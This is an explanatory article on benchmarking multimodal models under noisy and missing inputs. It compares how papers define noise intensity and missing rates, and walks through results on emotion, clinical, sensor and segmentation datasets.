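# Measuring how multimodal models lose accuracy when inputs are noisy and missing at the same time

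## Multimodal models and the two ways their inputs fail

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that bases one prediction on several kinds of input. A hospital model may combine a chest X-ray with a heart trace and laboratory values, and a model that recognises emotions may combine a speaker's words, voice and face. Researchers mostly develop and test such models on clean, complete inputs. Outside the laboratory, microphones pick up traffic noise, cameras lose focus, and whole streams of data are lost when a sensor or network connection fails, and often several of these problems occur at once. To measure how much accuracy a model loses as a result, a tester has to decide how to degrade the inputs, how to remove them, which combinations to try, and what to compare the results with.

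### From words, voice and face to one prediction

If a woman in a short video clip says "that's just great" about a cancelled train, her words alone suggest pleasure, but her flat voice and frown suggest the opposite. A program that has to label her emotion does better with all three. Each is a modality, meaning one kind of input to a model. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 15 multimodal datasets with shared test code, was designed to cover six research areas, including affective computing, the study of human feeling from signals like these.

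Words, sound waves and pixels have no common format, so each modality usually gets its own encoder, a network that turns the raw input into a vector (a list of numbers) that the rest of the model can use. These vectors can differ in length. In the kitchen-action tests of *MER-DG* (2026), which proposes a training method for multimodal models, the video encoder outputs 2,304 numbers and the audio encoder outputs 512.

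Fusion combines the modalities into one prediction. In early fusion, the inputs are concatenated and a single model processes them. In late fusion, each modality first goes through its own model, and the results are combined near the end. However, "late fusion" refers to two designs that handle missing inputs differently. Liang and colleagues use it for concatenating the encoders' vectors and training a classifier on the result. *Multimodal Learning Under Imperfect Data Conditions*, a survey by Liaqat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), uses it for designs in which each modality produces its own prediction and the program takes a vote or a weighted average. The program can still take a vote when the voice is missing, but a classifier that expects 2,304 numbers from one encoder and 512 from the voice encoder needs other values in place of the missing 512.

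### Absent inputs and damaged inputs

That something is often zeros. To simulate a lost modality, the *MER-DG* tests set the encoder's whole output to zero and run the rest of the model as normal. Other designs put a placeholder in the gap, estimate the missing vector from similar examples, or leave the modality out of the calculation. In all of these the gap is known. Software can generally detect that no camera frames have arrived, and the designer can decide in advance what should happen then. What remains is a shortage of evidence: the model has to name the woman's emotion without her face. (Zeros add a complication. A classifier whose training included no all-zero vectors may respond badly to one, so part of the measured loss can come from the filler and not from the missing input.)

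Nothing marks a damaged input as faulty. The camera still delivers frames, the encoder still turns them into 2,304 numbers, and the fusion step receives a vector in the usual form. If motion blur has made the frown look like a smile, the model has wrong evidence. Liaqat and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that corrupted modalities appear to be present but contribute misleading information, which makes them harder to detect and correct.

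A clinical model shows the difference in its arithmetic. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, treat each encoder as an expert that supplies an estimate μ and a precision τ, which is one divided by the variance, so that a high τ means a confident estimate. A further learned number r, between 0 and 1, scales that precision. For each coordinate of the model's internal representation, the fused estimate is

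(r₁τ₁μ₁ + r₂τ₂μ₂ + …) / (1 + r₁τ₁ + r₂τ₂ + …)

where the 1 comes from a weak prior centred on zero. An absent modality drops out of both sums, and no trace of it remains. A damaged one stays in both, and only a fall in its r or its τ can limit the harm.

In an invented example, one coordinate measures how pleased the speaker is, voice and face both give −1 with a precision of 4, and r is 1 for each. The fused estimate is −8/9, or −0.89. Without the face it is −4/5, or −0.80, which is nearly as good. If blur flips the face's estimate to +1 while its precision stays at 4, voice and face cancel and the fused estimate is 0. If the model then cuts the face's r to 0.1, the fused estimate recovers to −0.67. So a damaged face input can do much more harm than a missing one, unless the model lowers its weight.

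Palo and colleagues found mixed evidence that a trained model lowers the weight of a corrupted input. They trained their model to detect an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and laboratory values, without using the test corruptions in training. As they replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, the average r for that modality fell from 0.366 to 0.107. As they added noise to the ECG, its r first fell from 0.447 to 0.357, then rose to 0.513 at the most severe level. τ did not fall to compensate, so the ECG's effective precision, the product rτ, rose from 0.123 to 0.230, and the model gave the noisiest ECGs nearly twice the normal weight.

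These weights come from a single trained model, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. The damage to the predictions was also modest. Palo and colleagues measure the model's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over five training runs, severe ECG noise lowered AUROC from 0.758 to 0.745. Removing the ECG lowered it to 0.728, so in this case a very noisy input with too much weight was still better than none.

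### Metrics and datasets

Most results in this field are accuracies, the share of test items that a model labels correctly. Accuracy misleads when one class dominates. In another of Palo and colleagues' tasks, predicting death within 48 hours, only 2.73% of the observations are deaths, so a program that always predicts survival is right about 97% of the time. The F1 score guards against this. For one class it is 2PR/(P + R), where P, the precision (in a second sense of the word), is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and R, the recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds. With several classes, researchers average the F1 scores, weighting them either equally or by class size.

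Sentiment datasets need further metrics because their labels are numbers. Annotators score each clip from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and the model predicts this score.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and the labelled score. Lower is better.
- 7-class accuracy rounds each prediction to the nearest whole number and counts exact matches.
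- 2-class accuracy counts only whether the model gets positive or negative right. Papers differ on what to do with clips that annotators scored 0.

The same model can look mediocre on one of these metrics and excellent on another. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that *QA-MoE*, a sentiment model designed for imperfect inputs, scores 53.6% on 7-class accuracy, 88.2% on 2-class accuracy and 0.579 on MAE for the same clean test clips. Random guessing would get about 14% on 7-class accuracy and 50% on 2-class accuracy. Noise that shifts every predicted score by half a point can sharply lower 7-class accuracy while barely changing 2-class accuracy, so a ten-point loss in accuracy means little unless the reader knows which metric was used.

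Speech recognition has its own measure, word error rate, which is the number of wrong, omitted and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

Four datasets come up repeatedly:

- CMU-MOSI has 2,199 clips of people giving opinions on video, with words, voice and face, and sentiment labels.
- CMU-MOSEI is a larger set of the same kind, with 22,777 clips and labels for both sentiment and emotions.
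- CREMA-D has 7,442 clips in which 91 actors perform six emotions. Models use the sound and the picture.
- Kinetics-Sounds has about 19,000 clips of 34 actions with characteristic sounds, again with sound and picture.

The counts for the two CMU sets come from Liang and colleagues. The others come from *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper's experiments on CREMA-D illustrate how researchers usually test for bad inputs.

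### One fault at a time

Xia and colleagues propose DAGR, a penalty used only during training. It spreads out the vectors within each modality and pulls a clip's sound and picture vectors together only when they are further apart than a set tolerance. On clean CREMA-D clips, adding DAGR to an existing training method raises accuracy from 77.65% to 79.40%, which is about 13 more correct answers on the 744 test clips.

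Xia and colleagues tested how models with and without DAGR cope with bad inputs by running sweeps, which change one setting step by step, keep everything else fixed, and record the accuracy at each step. On CREMA-D, two sweeps test missing inputs by replacing either the sound or the picture with a placeholder at increasing probability. Four more test damaged inputs by adding noise to the sound, masking parts of its time and frequency range, deleting video frames, or covering a rectangle of the picture. Another nine sweeps use X-Fi, a sensing framework that recognises human activities from radar, WiFi and RFID (radio tags like those shops attach to goods). For each of these three signals, one sweep drops a share of the features, one adds random noise, and one deletes stretches of time.

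Each of the fifteen sweeps damages one modality and leaves the others intact. Accuracy falls steadily as the damage gets worse. The DAGR versions generally do better than the baselines. On CREMA-D, however, they do better at low and moderate levels of damage, and Xia and colleagues claim only that DAGR remains competitive when the damage is severe.

In the RFID sweeps, partly corrupted RFID input can lower accuracy more than fully missing RFID input, the reverse of the ECG case. The accuracies on clean data suggest why. The X-Fi baseline scores 90.09% with all three signals and 89.92% with radar and WiFi alone, so removing RFID barely lowers accuracy. When RFID is corrupted, the model still uses it, which can make a prediction wrong that radar and WiFi alone would have got right.

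Studies normally test one fault at a time. Liang and colleagues did this in 2021, plotting performance against each imperfection. Liaqat and colleagues collected 133 works on missing modalities and 84 on corrupted ones, and found that each earlier survey had classified methods for only one of the two problems. Palo and colleagues report results for missing and corrupted inputs in separate columns. For their four-modality mortality task, they tested 14 incomplete sets of inputs and 12 kinds of corruption (four modalities at three severities). They tested none of the 84 conditions that remove at least one modality and corrupt one of those that remain. Exceptions include Zhu and colleagues, who vary noise and missing inputs together on a grid.

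Separate sweeps make the cause of any drop plain, but they don't show what happens when the faults coincide. In the *MER-DG* tests, the baseline model recognises kitchen actions with 59.09% accuracy from clean video and sound. Strong noise in the video features lowers this to 51.14%, and removing the sound lowers it to 48.15%. Subtracting both losses, 7.95 points and 10.94 points, would predict 40.20% accuracy with both faults. But the 7.95-point loss was measured with clean sound available to make up for the noisy video, and without sound the same noise may lower accuracy far more. It may also lower accuracy less, since some of the clips that the model gets wrong because of the noise are probably clips that it gets wrong without sound anyway. The published results can't settle this because none of them combines both faults.

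The possible tests form a grid, with noise increasing along one side and missing inputs along the other, and each cell has its own accuracy. A noise sweep measures one edge of the grid and a missing-input sweep measures another, both starting from the corner where inputs are clean and complete. Every cell with both faults lies away from those edges, so neither sweep measures it. Finer steps or more training runs only make the measurements along the edges more precise.

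The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two emotion recognisers, A and B. They score the same when only the face is noisy (top row) and when only the voice is missing (left column). They differ only when the face is noisy and the voice is missing: A is right on 60% of the clips and B on 35%.

| | Clean face | Noisy face |
|---|---|---|
| Voice present | A: 80, B: 80 | A: 70, B: 70 |
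| Voice missing | A: 65, B: 65 | A: 60, B: 35 |

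## What noise intensity measures

To fill the "Noisy face" column, a tester must choose what kind of noise to add to the picture and how much. The noise intensity, λ, sets the amount. At 0 the inputs are clean, and higher values damage them more. A value of λ is meaningful only for a particular operator, the rule that turns a clean input into a damaged one. Operators have different units and maximum values. At the maximum, some operators destroy the input completely, while others preserve half or more of it.

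### The main operators

Additive Gaussian noise shifts every number in the input by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For voice and face features, Zhu and colleagues use

noisy value = clean value + ε, where ε has standard deviation λσ

and σ is a reference standard deviation (the typical spread of the values) from the training set. If a pitch feature has a standard deviation of 40 Hz, λ = 0.5 adds errors with a standard deviation of 20 Hz.

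Audio engineers express the same idea as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power is the mean squared value, which for a signal centred on zero equals its variance. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power. At −5 dB the signal-to-noise power ratio is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, so the noise has 3.16 times the signal's power and 1.78 times its standard deviation. For features with standard deviation σ, the SNR in decibels is −20 log₁₀ λ, so λ = 0.1 gives 20 dB, λ = 0.5 gives 6 dB and λ = 1 gives 0 dB. In the noisiest cells of Zhu and colleagues' grid, where λ = 0.7, the voice and face features still have about twice as much signal power as noise power, whereas an SNR of −5 dB would require λ = 1.78.

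Masking sets a share of the input values to zero. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, propose a training method called GIML that uses inputs with 0% to 100% of their values masked. At 100%, a picture is black. The share doesn't determine the pattern, since the masked values can be scattered or all in one place.

For text, the usual counterpart is word deletion. Zhu and colleagues replace each word's vector with zeros with probability λ. The damage varies from clip to clip. At λ = 0.3, a ten-word sentence loses three words on average, but about 3% of such sentences lose none. The damage also depends on which words are deleted. At λ = 0.5, "that's just great" loses "great", the only word that carries sentiment, half the time.

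Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and its intensity is the width of the averaging window in pixels. A 13-pixel window spans 4% of the width of a 320-pixel image but 20% of a 64-pixel thumbnail, so the same setting can be trivial or severe. Occlusion intensity is the share of the frame that is covered, but the effect on accuracy also depends on where the cover is. A black box over a tenth of the picture lowers accuracy a great deal if it hides the mouth and has no effect if it is in a corner.

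### Why 0.5 in one paper is not 0.5 in another

Researchers used to report results only on simulated noise they had chosen themselves, which made comparisons between models unfair. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolkit to fix this. It offers 15 ways to add noise to video clips, including reverberation, traffic noise, blur, black boxes and speech-recognition errors. It also separates the strength of the noise from the share of the clip it covers, whereas a single λ combines the two. One of its examples applies blur or a blank screen at intensity 0.5 to 80% of a clip.

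OpenVNA has no common unit for the intensity of different noise types. Its standard tests run blur from 0 to 10, white noise from an amplitude of 0 to 0.10, and noise recorded in a park from an amplitude of 0 to 1.0. On a Chinese sentiment dataset, five models trained without noise average 61.4% accuracy over the white-noise range and 61.1% over the park range, although the park range is ten times as wide. They average 76.9% over the blur range. This doesn't show that the models tolerate blurred images better than noisy sound, because 10 was a chosen limit for blur and a higher limit would probably have lowered the average.

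The meaning of a given noise intensity varies even more between papers. *Supervised Attention Mechanism for Low-quality Multimodal Data* (Mai, Han and Hu, 2025) uses λ in training for the share of clean signal kept, so a higher λ means less noise. The damaged features are λ × clean + (1 − λ) × noise. If signal and noise have the same standard deviation, λ = 0.1 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −19 dB, whereas Zhu and colleagues' λ = 0.1 gives +20 dB. Zhu and colleagues also use η for the missing rate, while Meng and Wei use it for the noise intensity.

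| Design | What a setting of 0.5 does |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, voice and face | Adds noise with half the features' standard deviation (6 dB) |
| Zhu and colleagues, text | Deletes each word with probability one half |
| Mai and colleagues, in training | Mixes equal parts of signal and noise (0 dB if their spreads match) |
| Meng and Wei, masking | Sets half the values to zero |
| Yuan and colleagues, blur | Blurs at one twentieth of the tested maximum |

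Even within one paper, λ may not have a fixed meaning. In a noise-only test using a protocol from Mai and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues report that QA-MoE has a mean absolute error of 0.660 on CMU-MOSI at λ = 0.7. In their grid, the cell with λ = 0.7 and nothing missing has a 7-class accuracy of 31.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because in the same paper's results on clean clips, the models with 7-class accuracies between 31% and 36% all have mean absolute errors above 0.93. Either the noise or the training must differ between the two tests, so a value of λ from one shouldn't be applied to the other.

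### Equal λ, unequal damage

When a tester applies one λ to every modality at once, as in Zhu and colleagues' grid, the modalities don't suffer equally. At λ = 1 every word is gone. The voice features at λ = 1 are at 0 dB, and a simple linear estimate can still recover half of their variance. (The recoverable share is 1/(1 + λ²), so at λ = 0.5 it is 80%, while half the words have already vanished.)

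Text also matters more to this task. QA-MoE reaches 87.2% 2-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI with only the words, against 63.7% with only the voice. Deleted words therefore probably cause most of the fall in accuracy along the grid's noise axis, unless the voice and face noise did unexpected harm.

### Noise in the features and noise in the recording

Zhu and colleagues add noise to features, the numbers that other software has already extracted from the recording. Yuan and colleagues can also damage the recording itself and extract the features afterwards. Blurring a face shifts many features together or stops the face tracker from detecting the face. Independent noise on 35 facial features can raise the corners of the mouth in one frame and lower them in the next, and can create combinations of features that no real face produces. A model can remove much of this independent noise by averaging,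 since averaging over 100 frames reduces the error to a tenth of that in one frame, but averaging doesn't remove blur that is present in every frame.

Noise in a recording can also affect another modality. OpenVNA gets the words by running speech recognition on the soundtrack, so traffic noise can corrupt the transcript as well as the voice. Adding noise directly to the voice features does not affect the transcript.

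Zhu and colleagues argue that extra variance in the features is an effective model of blur. OpenVNA's results give some reason to doubt that damaged features can stand in for damaged video. Yuan and colleagues retrained the same five models with added clips that had random gaps in their features. On the Chinese dataset, this raised average accuracy by 2.7 points when the test features also had random gaps, by 1.5 points under white noise in the soundtrack, and by 1.1 points under park noise. Under blur, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which is small enough to be chance, but the retraining clearly didn't help with blurred video. This evidence is indirect because the retraining used gaps rather than Gaussian noise. A direct test would compare the same model's accuracy on blurred videos and on features with added noise.

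### Three severity levels in a clinical study

In their task of detecting an enlarged heart, Palo and colleagues give each modality its own operator with three levels (mild, moderate and severe) instead of using a shared λ.

- For the chest X-ray, they mix the image with a blurred copy and add Gaussian noise. The blur window grows from 3 to 7 to 13 pixels, the blurred copy's share from 25% to 55% to 85%, and the noise's standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.10.
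- For the ECG, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, then clip the result to the normal range of −1 to 1.
- For the laboratory values, they mix in random numbers between 0 and 1, with a share of 25%, 60% or 100%. At the severe level no real value is left.

Keeping these operators out of training affects what the intensity axis measures, because a given level of noise disrupts a model less if it was trained on that kind.

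The table gives the AUROC of their own model, averaged over five training runs. With clean, complete inputs it is 0.7583.

| Damaged modality | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.7584 | 0.7570 | 0.7574 | 0.6853 |
| ECG | 0.7576 | 0.7553 | 0.7447 | 0.7278 |
| Laboratory values | 0.7645 | 0.7678 | 0.7687 | 0.7655 |

"Severe" damage to the X-ray barely changes the model's scores, even though losing the X-ray hurts the model more than losing any other input. A plausible reason is that an enlarged heart is a large shape, so its outline survives a 13-pixel blur on a 320-pixel image. Scores rise as damage to the laboratory values increases, but by no more than about one standard deviation between training runs, so this may be chance.

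The ECG noise levels can't be converted to decibels from the published settings, because scaling a trace to the range −1 to 1 fixes its extremes but not its standard deviation. Under severe noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would be −3.5 dB for a trace with a standard deviation of 0.2 and +2.5 dB for a trace with a standard deviation of 0.4.

For the mortality task, Palo and colleagues instead used one operator for all four modalities. It zeroes each feature with a set probability and adds Gaussian noise, with both the probability and the noise level set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Every model received the same random draws, which removes one source of chance variation from the comparison. At identical settings, corrupting the structured records and the physiological time series still reduced performance considerably more than corrupting the X-ray or the text.

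### Ways to make the axis comparable

The simplest remedy is to report noise intensity in a physical unit, such as decibels for sound, along with the type of noise and the point at which the tester added it. This makes the test repeatable, but noises at the same level may not do the same harm. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, for example, a hiss and a passing conversation probably reduce accuracy by different amounts.

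A second way is to measure how far the damage moves the encoder's output. Meng and Wei calculate the cosine distance (a measure of the angle) between the features of the clean input and those of the damaged one. GIML includes an estimator that predicts the noise intensity, and on CREMA-D its predictions have rank correlations of 0.955 to 0.991 with that distance. These results include Gaussian noise, although the estimator was trained only on masks. A rank correlation measures only whether the order of the levels agrees, so it doesn't show that equal steps in the estimate are equal steps in damage. The method also assumes that a larger distance means a greater loss of the information the task needs. A shift that changes only the apparent lighting would count as much as an equally large one that turns a frown into a smile.

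Matching the accuracy that each modality retains on its own comes closer to the question. The tester trains a unimodal baseline for each modality, runs a noise sweep on it, and calculates

retained share = (accuracy at this level − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

Suppose a voice-only model classifies six emotions with 60% accuracy and a face-only model does so with 50%. Chance is 16.7%, so the points halfway between chance and these scores are about 38% and 33%. If the voice model falls to 38% at −2 dB and the face model falls to 33% with 40% of the frame covered, the tester can treat those two settings as the same noise level.

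Matching noise levels by unimodal accuracy works only when that accuracy starts well above chance. In Meng and Wei's tests on CMU-MOSI, raising the masked share from 10% to 50% lowers GIML's score by ten points when it has only text, but by about one point when it has only sound, where it starts at 55% on a two-way choice. A test set of CREMA-D's size, 744 clips, gives a standard error of nearly two points at 60% accuracy, so a one-point fall is too small to divide into levels. Matching also assumes that the multimodal model reacts to the noise as the unimodal baseline does. Finally, two kinds of noise can leave the same accuracy while one lowers the model's confidence and the other causes confident errors, which fusion handles very differently.

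The last option is to divide the drop in score from noise by the drop from removing the modality. In Palo and colleagues' table, this ratio is 1% for severe X-ray damage and 45% for severe ECG noise. The ratio is meaningless for the laboratory values because removing them doesn't lower the score. Whichever method a tester picks, the noise levels should be calibrated on one fixed reference model. If the levels are calibrated separately for each model, the most robust model gets the strongest noise, and its advantage disappears from the results.

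### Does the strongest noise equal a missing input?

Several groups put noise and absence on one scale. Zhu and colleagues place clean data at one end of a reliability spectrum and missing data at the other. Meng and Wei treat degradation as a continuum from mild corruption to complete absence. Mai and colleagues regard a missing modality as a special case of a noisy one, in which the affected modality and the noise pattern are known. They fill the gap with Gaussian noise. In the later *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution*, Mai, Han and Hu (2026) keep that view and train a quality estimator to score pure noise as 0.

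There are good practical reasons to treat noisy and missing inputs alike. One model can then handle every condition, and some real faults don't fit clearly into either category. For example, a camera with its lens cap on still delivers frames, and it makes little difference whether we call them damaged or missing.

Whether the strongest noise removes the input entirely depends on the operator. Masking, word deletion and replacement by random numbers can remove all of the original input, but additive noise always leaves some of it, and much of it remains at 0 dB, where Zhu and colleagues' scale stops. The middle of the scale is also uncertain. The 2026 paper gives specific target scores only to pure noise and to inputs that already yield very accurate predictions. It only ranks the inputs in between, because absolute quality labels are hard to determine.

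Palo and colleagues argue that noisy and missing inputs are distinct problems, because a model must first detect that a corrupted input is unreliable. In their own fusion formula, however, a corrupted modality has no more influence than an absent one when r = 0. Both sides can therefore agree that pure noise contains no information, but they differ over whether a model can be relied on to detect it.

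GIML's weighting rule can give weight to a missing input. With two modalities, the weight of the voice is 2f²/(v² + f²), where v and f are the estimated noise intensities of voice and face. If the voice is absent (v = 1) and the face is clean (f = 0), the voice gets a weight of 0, as it should. If the face is half masked (f = 0.5), the absent voice gets 0.4 and the face 1.6, so a fifth of the total weight goes to an input that contains nothing, unless the program also records that the voice is missing.

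A direct test is to replace a modality with pure noise and compare the result with openly removing that modality. Palo and colleagues' severe laboratory condition comes close to this. For nine of their eleven multimodal models, the AUROC with random laboratory values is within 0.004 of the AUROC with none. This is weak support for the single scale, because most of these models lose little when the laboratory values are removed, and the random values still came with intact markers of which tests the patient had had. Where the modality matters more, the results are mixed. GIML does far worse with very noisy sound than with no sound on CREMA-D, but better on Kinetics-Sounds.

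I would therefore treat absence as a separate condition, not as the highest value of λ. In Zhu and colleagues' test at λ = 0.7, noise removes about 70% of the words before the missing rate is applied, so for text the grid's two axes partly measure the same fault.

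## What the missing rate measures

Researchers use the missing rate, η, for at least four different quantities. A rate of 50% leaves the model with a different amount of input under each definition, so it does not always mean that half of the input is gone.

- The chance per modality is the probability that a given modality disappears from a given clip. The program draws separately for words, voice and face.
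- The slot rate is the share of all modality slots that are empty. A test set of 1,000 clips with three modalities has 3,000 slots.
- The incomplete share is the share of clips that lack at least one modality.
- The blanked share is the share of each signal, usually of its time steps, that the tester sets to zero. Every modality still arrives, but with holes in it.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same symbol, r%, for removing whole modalities and for removing features within one modality. Meng and Wei count blanked features as noise, so a soundtrack with half its values set to zero could go on either the noise axis or the missing-rate axis of the grid.

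### Fifty per cent of three modalities

If each of three modalities has an independent 50% chance of being missing, all eight combinations of present and missing are equally likely. Out of eight clips, on average, one is complete, three are missing one modality, three are missing two, and one is empty. The model can only guess on an empty clip. If the task is a two-way choice and the model gets 80% of the other clips right and half of the empty ones, its overall accuracy is about 76%. Better fusion cannot recover the four points lost to empty clips.

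Most testers therefore rule out empty clips. *MissBench* (2026) and *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), two benchmarks for models that infer people's feelings, exclude the empty combination and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. This lowers the slot rate. At a 50% chance, the seven remaining combinations have 21 slots between them, of which 9 are empty, or 42.9%. For any chance p and three modalities,

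slot rate = p(1 + p) / (1 + p + p²)

so a nominal 90% removes only 63% of the slots. A program can also avoid empty clips by putting back one modality at random, in which case a 50% chance removes 45.8%. A paper that mentions only that at least one modality remains leaves the reader to guess between these figures.

The table shows what a setting of 50% does to clips with three modalities.

| What the 50% refers to | Whole modalities removed | Clips lacking at least one | Clips with nothing left |
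|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per modality, empty clips allowed | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance per modality, empty clips excluded | 42.9% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Slot rate, empty clips excluded | 50% | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Incomplete share, one modality lost from each | 16.7% | 50% | 0% |
| Blanked share | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same slot rate can leave different shares of clips complete, because it doesn't fix how the missing modalities are spread across clips. Three quarters of the clips could lose two modalities each while the rest stay complete, or half could lose two and half could lose one, leaving none complete.

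The share of patients with incomplete data can greatly overstate how much data is missing. *No Modality Left Behind* (Fürböck, Weiser and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict how long brain-cancer patients survive from four types of MRI scan. In its harshest setting, only 25% of the training patients have all four scans, but each of the others lacks exactly one, so only 19% of the scans are missing. In another experiment, also with 25% of patients complete, the others lack between one and three scans. If one, two and three missing scans are equally likely, 37.5% of the scans are missing, twice the share in the first experiment.

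These rates also apply to the training data. As the share of patients with complete data fell from 100% to 25%, a standard model that discards patients with incomplete data fell from a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.49 to 0.38. At 25%, it had only about 44 of the 177 training patients to train on, so the drop is mostly due to the small training set.

### Why 70% means two thirds

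If every clip must keep at least one of its three modalities, it can lose at most two, so the slot rate can't exceed two thirds. *CyIN* (2026), a training method for complete and incomplete inputs, gives the limit for U modalities as (U − 1)/U, which is 50% for two modalities and 75% for four. It tests three modalities at rates from 0 to 0.7 and calls 0.7 an approximation of the maximum. *MSRGF* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the condition it labels 70% uses a rate of 2/3. *GCNet* (2022), a model for recognising emotions in conversation, had already reported results at rates from 0.0 to 0.7.

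At the limit, every clip has exactly one modality, so the "70%" condition tests prediction from a single input. Zhuang and colleagues' results with MSRGF, a model that estimates missing features from the available ones, are consistent with this. On CMU-MOSEI, MSRGF classifies clips as positive or negative with 87.5% accuracy from the words alone, 65.2% from the voice and 66.4% from the face. The average of the three is 73.0%, close to the model's 72.7% accuracy in the 70% condition.

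The label also makes the end of the curve look flatter than it is. The step from 60% to "70%" covers only 6.7 points of slot rate. MSRGF loses 2.0 points of accuracy over that step, which is slightly more per slot removed than the 2.6 points it loses between 40% and 50%.

### Equal rates, unequal losses

Even an exact slot rate does not show which modality is missing. Removing the voice from every clip gives a slot rate of one third, and so does removing the words. On CMU-MOSEI, MSRGF scores 88.2% with all three modalities, 87.2% without the voice, and 67.3% without the words.

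*MissBench* tests models with either one chance of being missing for all modalities or a separate chance for each. Both kinds of test can have the same average chance. For example, chances of 80% for the words and 10% each for voice and face average 33%, but the words are then missing from more than twice as many clips as they would be with 33% for each.

The differences are larger still for the sensors on a car. In *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested five models that label every pixel of a simulated street scene as road, pedestrian, sky or another class. The models combine a colour camera, a depth map, LiDAR (distance measurement by laser) and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that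 either covers, calculated for each of 25 classes and then averaged. A perfect score is 100.

Liao and colleagues simulated a failed sensor by setting its data to zero. The table shows results for CMNeXt, a model that treats the colour camera as its main input.

| Sensors that work | Slot rate | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 66.33 |
| All except the event camera | 25% | 66.38 |
| All except LiDAR | 25% | 66.27 |
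| All except the colour camera | 25% | 50.98 |
| All except depth | 25% | 22.92 |
| Depth alone | 75% | 50.59 |
| Colour camera alone | 75% | 22.50 |
| Event camera alone | 75% | 3.16 |
| LiDAR alone | 75% | 2.86 |

CMNeXt scores more than twice as high with depth alone as with every input except depth. It loses 43 points without depth and 15 without the colour camera, and the other four models also lose more without depth than without the camera. Liao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that CMNeXt relies too much on the camera, because it has the largest drop of the five models when the camera fails.

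Setting part of the depth data to zero lowers the score disproportionately. With the other sensors intact, CMNeXt scores 47.77 when a quarter of the depth values are zero, 38.26 when half are, and 30.06 when three quarters are. Zeroing just a quarter causes 43% of the drop that removing all the depth data causes. One possible reason is that the model processes the zeros as real measurements.

Liao and colleagues also average scores over all the sensor combinations, and the top model depends on the failure rate they assume. If the 15 non-empty combinations are weighted equally, as they would be with a 50% chance of failure per sensor, a model called MAGIC leads with 44.97 and StitchFusion scores 41.98. With a 5% chance, StitchFusion leads with 65.80 and MAGIC scores 64.47. The 5% rate is probably closer to that of a working car, and at that rate the average depends mostly on how well a model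 does when no sensor is missing.

The benchmark tests noise separately, with all four sensors running, so none of the published conditions combines noise with a missing sensor. Liao and colleagues add Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels at their extreme values) together at three levels. The event data get only the salt-and-pepper noise. CMNeXt falls to 35.23 at the lowest level and to 2.31 at the highest. Every test uses models trained on clean data from all four sensors.

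### Missing streams and gaps within a stream

On CMU-MOSEI, MSRGF scores 76.6% when half the modality slots are empty and 81.1% when the tester blanks half the time steps in every modality. With empty slots, many clips have no words. With blanking, a clip keeps about half its words, which is often enough to tell praise from complaint.

Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *MuteBench*, with six fusion models and nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets. They removed either whole channels or contiguous blocks of each signal, at rates of 20% and 50%. Each block was 5% to 10% of the signal's length. They trained each model three times on each dataset under each condition, including a clean one, for a total of 810 runs.

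Averaged over all models and datasets, missing channels lowered AUROC by 0.021 at the 20% rate and by 0.050 at the 50% rate. Gaps lowered it by 0.009 and 0.030. Missing channels did more harm than gaps on seven of the nine datasets. The table shows the average drop in AUROC over the six models at the 50% rate for five of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | What counts as a modality | Missing channels | Gaps |
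|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 4 input streams | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| Sleep-EDF (sleep stages) | 5 channels | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| PTB-XL (heart diagnoses) | 12 ECG leads | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing (heart diagnoses) | 12 ECG leads | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| WESAD (stress and mood) | 2 wrist sensors | 0.030 | 0.033 |

The differences in the middle column explain some of the pattern. The leads of an ECG record the same heartbeat from different angles, so the remaining leads can largely replace a missing one. The streams in MIMIC-IV include images, text and hourly measurements, which can't replace each other as easily. However, the gaps affect only inputs with a time axis, so the image and text features may be spared. Palo and colleagues count a whole ECG as one modality, so their "missing ECG" removes every lead, whereas a 50% rate on PTB-XL leaves about six.

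WESAD has only two channels, and every sample must keep at least one. If each channel has a 50% chance of loss, this rule lowers the slot rate to between 33% and 38%, depending on how the program avoids empty samples. The gaps still remove half of both signals. WESAD may be an exception only because its two 50% conditions remove different amounts of data.

The size of the loss also depends on the model. Averaged over the four missing-data conditions, AUROC fell by 0.012 for ShaSpec, which separates what the channels share from what is specific to each, and by 0.049 for FuseMoE, which routes inputs to specialised subnetworks.

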